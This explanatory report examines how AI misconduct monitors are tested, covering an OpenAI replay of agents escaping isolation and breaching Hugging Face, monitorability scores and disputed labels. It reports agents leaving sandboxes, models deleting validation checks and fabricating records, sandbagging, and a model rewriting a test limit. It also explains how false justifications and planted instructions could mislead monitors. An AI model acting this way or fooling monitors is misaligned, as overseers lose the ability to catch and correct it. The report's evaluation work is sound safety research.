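OpenAI tested whether the October system would have helped in July by replaying the behaviour recorded in the Hugging Face incident with the new monitors running. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes the warning "would have given our responders time to interrupt the activity", as quoted in The Tribune. Nobody outside the company has published a validation of the replay.

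In September, a model in training found a way to reach the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused its frontier reinforcement learning to strengthen containment. This incident is better evidence than the replay, because OpenAI could not have adjusted its monitors to it in advance, and its staff had to respond to a real alert.

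Neither case shows whether the monitors resist false justifications or injected instructions. The replay used a recording of agents that had worked without a misalignment monitor reading their reasoning, so the agents couldn't adapt to the new monitors. If the recording contained no convincing excuse and no instruction to a monitor, even an easily misled monitor could have raised the alert.

The misconduct was also easy to notice. An agent that leaves an isolated network creates traffic that logs can record, and few excuses would make leaving acceptable. An agent that deletes a test or invents an obstacle has many more plausible excuses available.

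The size of the incident made detection easier as well, since an alert on any of the agents would have been enough. Suppose 100 agents took part in the first half hour, and the monitor had only a 3% chance of flagging each one. If those chances were independent, the probability of at least one alert would be:

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

A monitor that missed 97% of bad runs could therefore still do well in such a replay. But if every agent had read the same injected instruction, the chances would not be independent, because that instruction could make the monitor pass all of their runs.

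OpenAI could make the replay more informative by adding false justifications to the recorded reasoning without changing the actions, as Khalifa and colleagues did with web agents. It could also plant harmless instructions in the tool results, as ICML did in the papers it sent to reviewers. OpenAI already tests its monitors on simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, which might include such cases.

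OpenAI also has auditor agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave. They have found models removing validation checks that blocked their progress and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI says that eliciting such failures lets it test whether its safeguards would still detect them. Removing a validation check is similar to the deleted-test example, so these audits could provide realistic cases in which a model has a reason to invent an excuse.

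### What outside assessors will test

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards. A team of six from Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess, among other claims, that "reasoning behind subversion would be detectable".

Mother Jones criticises the limits on this work. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons, and it chooses which staff Apollo can speak to. Apollo says OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

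monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that outside evaluators test a monitor's coverage separately from its ability to detect misconduct. Most of the figures OpenAI has published concern coverage and speed. Apollo's claim about detectable reasoning comes closer to the monitor's ability, but it mainly addresses omission. The reasoning behind an act of sabotage could be plainly visible in the trace, and a reviewer could still accept the excuse that came with it.

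## Measuring whether a monitor can be relied on

OpenAI has a standard test of how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning. Guan, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *Monitoring Monitorability* in December 2025, and OpenAI now reports results from it in the system cards of its reasoning models. The test mainly measures how readable a model's reasoning is when nobody is trying to mislead the monitor, so its scores don't show how well a monitor resists a convincing false justification or an injected instruction.

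### What the OpenAI suite tests

To test a monitor, researchers need to know what really happened in each run. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations, covering 24 environments, that determine this in one of three ways.

Intervention evaluations change something in the agent's input, such as adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the agent's answer. Process evaluations use problems with few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that a model can solve only with certain theorems. Experts list the solutions in advance, and the monitor has to detect which steps the model took. Outcome-property evaluations use tasks where researchers can reliably measure a property of the output. In one, the agent gets coding tests that it supposedly can't pass honestly, so the researchers count a full pass as cheating and check whether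 the monitor noticed.

Many of these tasks involve no misconduct. Some test whether a monitor can follow ordinary reasoning, and others test for social bias or sycophancy (agreeing with the user too readily).

### The score

The suite multiplies the share of positive cases that the monitor flags (the true positive rate, or TPR) by the share of negative cases that it passes (the true negative rate, or TNR):

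g-mean² = TPR × TNR

Suppose an agent cheats in 50 of 250 runs. A monitor flags 40 of those 50 and passes 180 of the 200 honest runs, so its true positive rate (TPR) is 0.80, its true negative rate (TNR) is 0.90, and its score, the product of the two, is 0.72. A monitor that flagged nothing would be right about 80% of the runs but would score 0, and one that flagged everything would also score 0. Flagging half the runs at random gives 0.25, which Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues treat as chance in *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*. They prefer this score to F1 because F1 ignores true negatives.

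The score gives both rates equal weight, whereas an operator usually has far more acceptable runs than bad ones. Three quite different monitors can all score 0.72:

| TPR | TNR | g-mean² | Misses in 100 bad runs | False alarms in 9,900 acceptable runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 10 | 1,980 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 20 | 990 |
| 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 25 | 396 |

In an intervention evaluation, researchers cannot tell whether the hint caused the answer in any particular run. They can calculate only the minimum share of answers it influenced, as in the medical-diagnosis study, and they measure the monitor's TPR against that minimum. If a model gives a certain wrong answer in 20 of 100 runs without a hint and in 50 of 100 with one, the hint must have influenced at least 30 of the 50 answers given with the hint, or 60%. A monitor that reports the hint's influence in at least 60%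 of those 50 runs has a TPR of 1. If it reports that influence in only 24 of them, or 48%, its TPR is 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80.

Under this calculation, a monitor could identify the wrong runs and still get a perfect score. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that the score uses observed outcomes, while whether the hint caused an answer is a counterfactual question about what the model would have answered in the same run without the hint.

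The true negatives may also be mislabeled. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, which includes the medical-diagnosis task, omits the true negative rate because a hint may influence a run that doesn't end in the hinted answer. For instance, a model might reject the hint and switch to a third option. The metric would then count a monitor's correct detection of the hint's influence as a false alarm.

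### Longer reasoning and larger models

In almost every setting OpenAI studied, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors limited to actions and final outputs. Most frontier reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, but monitorability scores were very low on Scruples, a test of sycophancy.

Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. To study the effect of size, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about a hundred, then compared them at equal capability. A developer could often replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, is similarly capable and is easier to monitor. The replacement requires extra computation or slightly lowers capability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one medium-sized model didn't fit the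 trend.

Monitorability rose early in two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs and then changed little on average. But on some tasks that the model could do with less reasoning, such as science questions with a hint that revealed the answer, its traces became shorter and its monitorability fell.

Larger monitors generally did better, and letting a monitor reason for longer helped more when it could read the agent's reasoning. Asking the agent follow-up questions, such as whether it had used the hint, also helped. Most of that benefit came from the reasoning the agent wrote before replying rather than from the reply itself. This fits the earlier finding that models seldom admit the real reason for an answer when asked.

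OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has newer results from the suite, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. When the monitor read only the reasoning, Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths, largely because its traces were shorter and more often nearly empty. When the monitor read only the actions, Astra scored higher. In two environments this was a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often cited what had influenced them. In ShadeArena, where agents carry out a hidden harmful task, Astra scored higher because it concealed confidential figures less skilfully than GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI notes that it tried just as hard.

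### Readability and resistance

A monitorability score depends on both the agent and the monitor. OpenAI compares agents by keeping the monitor the same, and it has compared monitors by having them all monitor GPT-5 Thinking. Neither comparison shows how well a monitor would perform on text chosen to mislead it.

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why a trace might not help a monitor: the relevant information is missing, or the monitor can't understand it. The paper doesn't require the trace to be complete, so an agent doing long multiplication can leave out 2 × 2 = 4 because the monitor can fill in that step. But a false justification can mislead a monitor even when the monitor fully understands it.

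Two monitors with similar scores on ordinary traces can differ a lot in how easily false justifications mislead them, as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did when they judged web tasks. To measure how well a monitor resists them, researchers have to keep the agent's behaviour fixed and change only the text the monitor reads. They do this when they test a monitor with and without the agent's reasoning, or when they calculate a judgment flip rate.

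The suite is still useful for deciding whether to monitor reasoning at all. If a model's traces contain almost nothing about its misconduct, even a monitor that resists every excuse will miss most of the misconduct that isn't visible in the model's actions. The Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 brief recommends developing standards to measure monitorability and using monitorability as a key metric when deciding whether to deploy a model. A developer that followed this advice without also testing the monitor against false justifications could approve one that any plausible excuse would mislead.

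### Disputed labels

In August 2026, researchers who had worked with the released part of OpenAI's suite published a critique of it. They considered the suite a valuable step but said the field still needs better evaluations. They argued that only the outcome-property evaluations measure how well monitoring detects misconduct. The other two kinds measure how fully a model reports what influenced it or which steps it took.

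They also found that the intervention evaluations discard most of their questions, because the suite keeps a question only if the hint clearly changes the model's answers. The critics tested three DeepSeek models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. On average, 19% to 24% of questions from the AIME mathematics competition qualified, as did 16% to 17% of science questions from GPQA and 3% to 5% of questions from another mathematics set. Different questions qualify for different models, so two models' scores on the same benchmark may be based on largely different questions.

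Guan and colleagues had explained their strict filtering in their original paper, four months earlier. Scores on a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) had seemed to fall late in training. When they read the samples, they found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so the monitor was losing points for failing to detect an influence that was only random variation in the answers.

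OpenAI's new method uses separate samples to choose questions and to score them, because using the same samples would favour questions where chance had exaggerated the effect. OpenAI samples each question 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without. It uses 18 samples from each set to decide whether the question qualifies, and the other 12 to calculate the score. A question qualifies if the measured effect is more than 1.96 times its standard error. With the new filter, too few sandbagging questions qualified late in training for OpenAI to report a score, and the apparent decline disappeared.

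This answers the objection about noise but makes the shortage of questions worse. With 18 samples on each side, even a rise from 20% to 50% in how often the hinted answer appears only just qualifies. The remaining scores are also rough, because with 12 runs, a single run changes a measured rate by more than 8 percentage points. More samples per question would help with both problems, at greater cost.

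The outcome-property evaluations have a different weakness, which is that coding tasks meant to be impossible may be solvable. The suite creates these tasks by taking a known solution and setting a limit on length or running time that is several times stricter, but the known solution may be far from the shortest possible. In one case, a 1,317-character solution led to a limit of 96 characters, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a valid program in 93. The suite would label that run as cheating and count a miss against a monitor that correctly passed it.

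Stricter limits can cause the opposite problem. Another task had a limit of 20 characters. The model decided this must be a typo, changed the limit in the test file to 2,000 and wrote a working solution. The critics leaned towards calling this cheating, though they found some of the model's arguments fairly convincing. The model also had no way to ask the user what the limit should be. If the people who write the labels can't agree whether an excuse is good, a score based on those labels can't be used to tell whether the excuse misled the monitor.

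The critics reran four versions of these tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Of 750 runs, 72 passed every test, and one critic read all 72. In the version with a strict time limit and an explicit instruction not to cheat, all 14 passing runs were honest solutions. In the two versions with a length limit, the monitor's g-mean² rose by about 17 percentage points when the critics counted as cheating only the runs that cheated without a good rationale, instead of every passing run. These figures come from one agent, one monitor and one person's labels, but they show how much a score can depend on the definition of cheating.

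The April follow-up doesn't address these labels, but OpenAI found similar problems when it reviewed Astra's results. In a test of whether the agent waits for the user's confirmation, most misses at longer trace lengths came from disagreements between the monitor and the grader, such as over which file operation needed approval. In the coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol lost marks because the monitor flagged honest runs in which the model had tried hacks and then undone them.

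Researchers cannot test whether a monitor detects misbehaviour if the agent never misbehaves. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) ran the released evaluations on DiffusionGemma, a variant of the open model Gemma, but the model never misbehaved on the open outcome-property dataset. OpenAI expects this to happen more often as models become better aligned, and also warns that agents may recognise that they are being tested. The critics would prefer a collection of real incidents with reliable labels, though they doubt that AI companies would release their own.

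### Easy tests and very hard ones

A monitor can also do well because the test is too easy. *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails* argues that current language models score so highly on existing monitoring benchmarks that the benchmarks can no longer distinguish good methods from better ones. It introduces five harder tasks, and *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, presented at ICML 2026, has nine. On those nine, frontier monitors with optimised prompts often did no better than chance, and neither did human reviewers.

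Ivanova and colleagues describe one such task, in which a monitor reads part of a trace by the open model Qwen3-32B and predicts whether the model will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. The correct answer was yes in half the cases, but GPT-5.2 answered yes in 97% to 100% of them when asked for only a yes or no. A monitor that always answers yes is right half the time and has a g-mean² of 0. Activation probes did well on the same task, so the information existed, but the monitor couldn't get it from the text.

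These results don't contradict OpenAI's finding that most models are fairly easy to monitor. Ivanova and colleagues looked for tasks on which reading the reasoning isn't enough, and one of them, predicting when a model will stop thinking, has little to do with misconduct. The tasks are good for comparing new methods. But a monitor could score low on them and still catch a deleted test, or score high on an easy benchmark and still miss one when the agent had a good excuse.

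### What a pooled figure hides

Even with correct labels and a suitable level of difficulty, a single figure can hide the cases for which the operator needs the monitor to read the reasoning. Suppose a test set has 100 cases of misconduct. In 77 of them the actions give the misconduct away, and in the other 23 only the reasoning does. A monitor catches all 77 and 2 of the 23:

(77 + 2) / 100 = 79%

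The monitor catches 2 of the 23 cases that depend on the reasoning, or about 9%. An action-only monitor that caught the same 77 other cases would score 77%, so reading the reasoning adds only two percentage points.

The pooled figure also makes a collapse in detection look like a modest decline. If the monitor had caught 20 of the 23 in an earlier test, its overall result would have fallen from 97% to 79%, which might lead an operator to adjust a threshold. But catching 2 instead of 20 means that the monitor has almost stopped detecting misconduct that appears only in the reasoning.

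The monitor's score also depends on the mix of cases. With 50 cases of each kind and the same catch rates, it would be about 54%. A monitor with a published score of 79% would therefore give very different protection to an operator whose agents mostly commit obvious violations and to one whose agents mostly sandbag. Shiromani and Richter (2026), in *A False Average*, recommend reporting a monitor's accuracy separately on the cases that depend on the reasoning.

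That group has to be large enough to estimate the catch rate precisely. With 2 of 23 cases caught, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from about 1% to 28%. With 200 cases, the margin of error would be at most about 7 percentage points.

Researchers can select cases for the group by running an action-only monitor and taking the ones it misses, but they need a separate run to measure the baseline. Some of the missed cases will be close calls that the monitor would catch on another attempt, so using the same run for both would make reading the reasoning seem more helpful than it is. Guan and colleagues similarly use separate samples to choose questions and score them.

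The OpenAI suite doesn't separate tasks that need written reasoning from tasks that may not. Researchers can compare its results with and without the reasoning, but its overall score combines both kinds of task. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* notes that Guan and colleagues did not measure how necessary the reasoning was for each task, so a high average could come mainly from either kind.

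### A useful test report

An evaluation of a monitor should test the same runs under several conditions and report the number of cases in each group.

| Runs | Actions only | Reasoning added | False justifications added | Instructions planted in files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct visible in the actions (77) | 77 caught | 74 caught | 66 caught | 58 caught |
| Misconduct visible only in the reasoning (23) | 0 caught | 19 caught | 5 caught | 8 caught |
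| Acceptable runs (1,000) | 20 flagged | 30 flagged | 29 flagged | 30 flagged |

From the actions alone, the monitor catches 77 cases. When it also reads ordinary reasoning, it catches 93, but it raises ten more false alarms and misses three cases that it had caught from the actions alone. When the reasoning contains false justifications, it catches 71, fewer than it does without reading any reasoning.

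The columns for false justifications and planted instructions should stay separate because the two failures need different remedies. If the action-only monitor reads tool results, it also needs a test with planted instructions.

The acceptable runs should include some that look bad, such as one where the agent tries a shortcut and then undoes it, or deletes a test that really was a duplicate. Otherwise, a monitor could reject every explanation and still have a low false-alarm rate, and the operator would learn of the problem only after deployment. Some acceptable runs should also contain planted instructions, since an attacker may want to overwhelm reviewers with false alarms.

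The report should also name the monitor's model and give its prompt and alert threshold, because changing any of these can affect the results. For the labels, it should explain who decided what counted as misconduct and how often a second person agreed. In disputed cases, such as the 20-character limit, it could give the results under both definitions.
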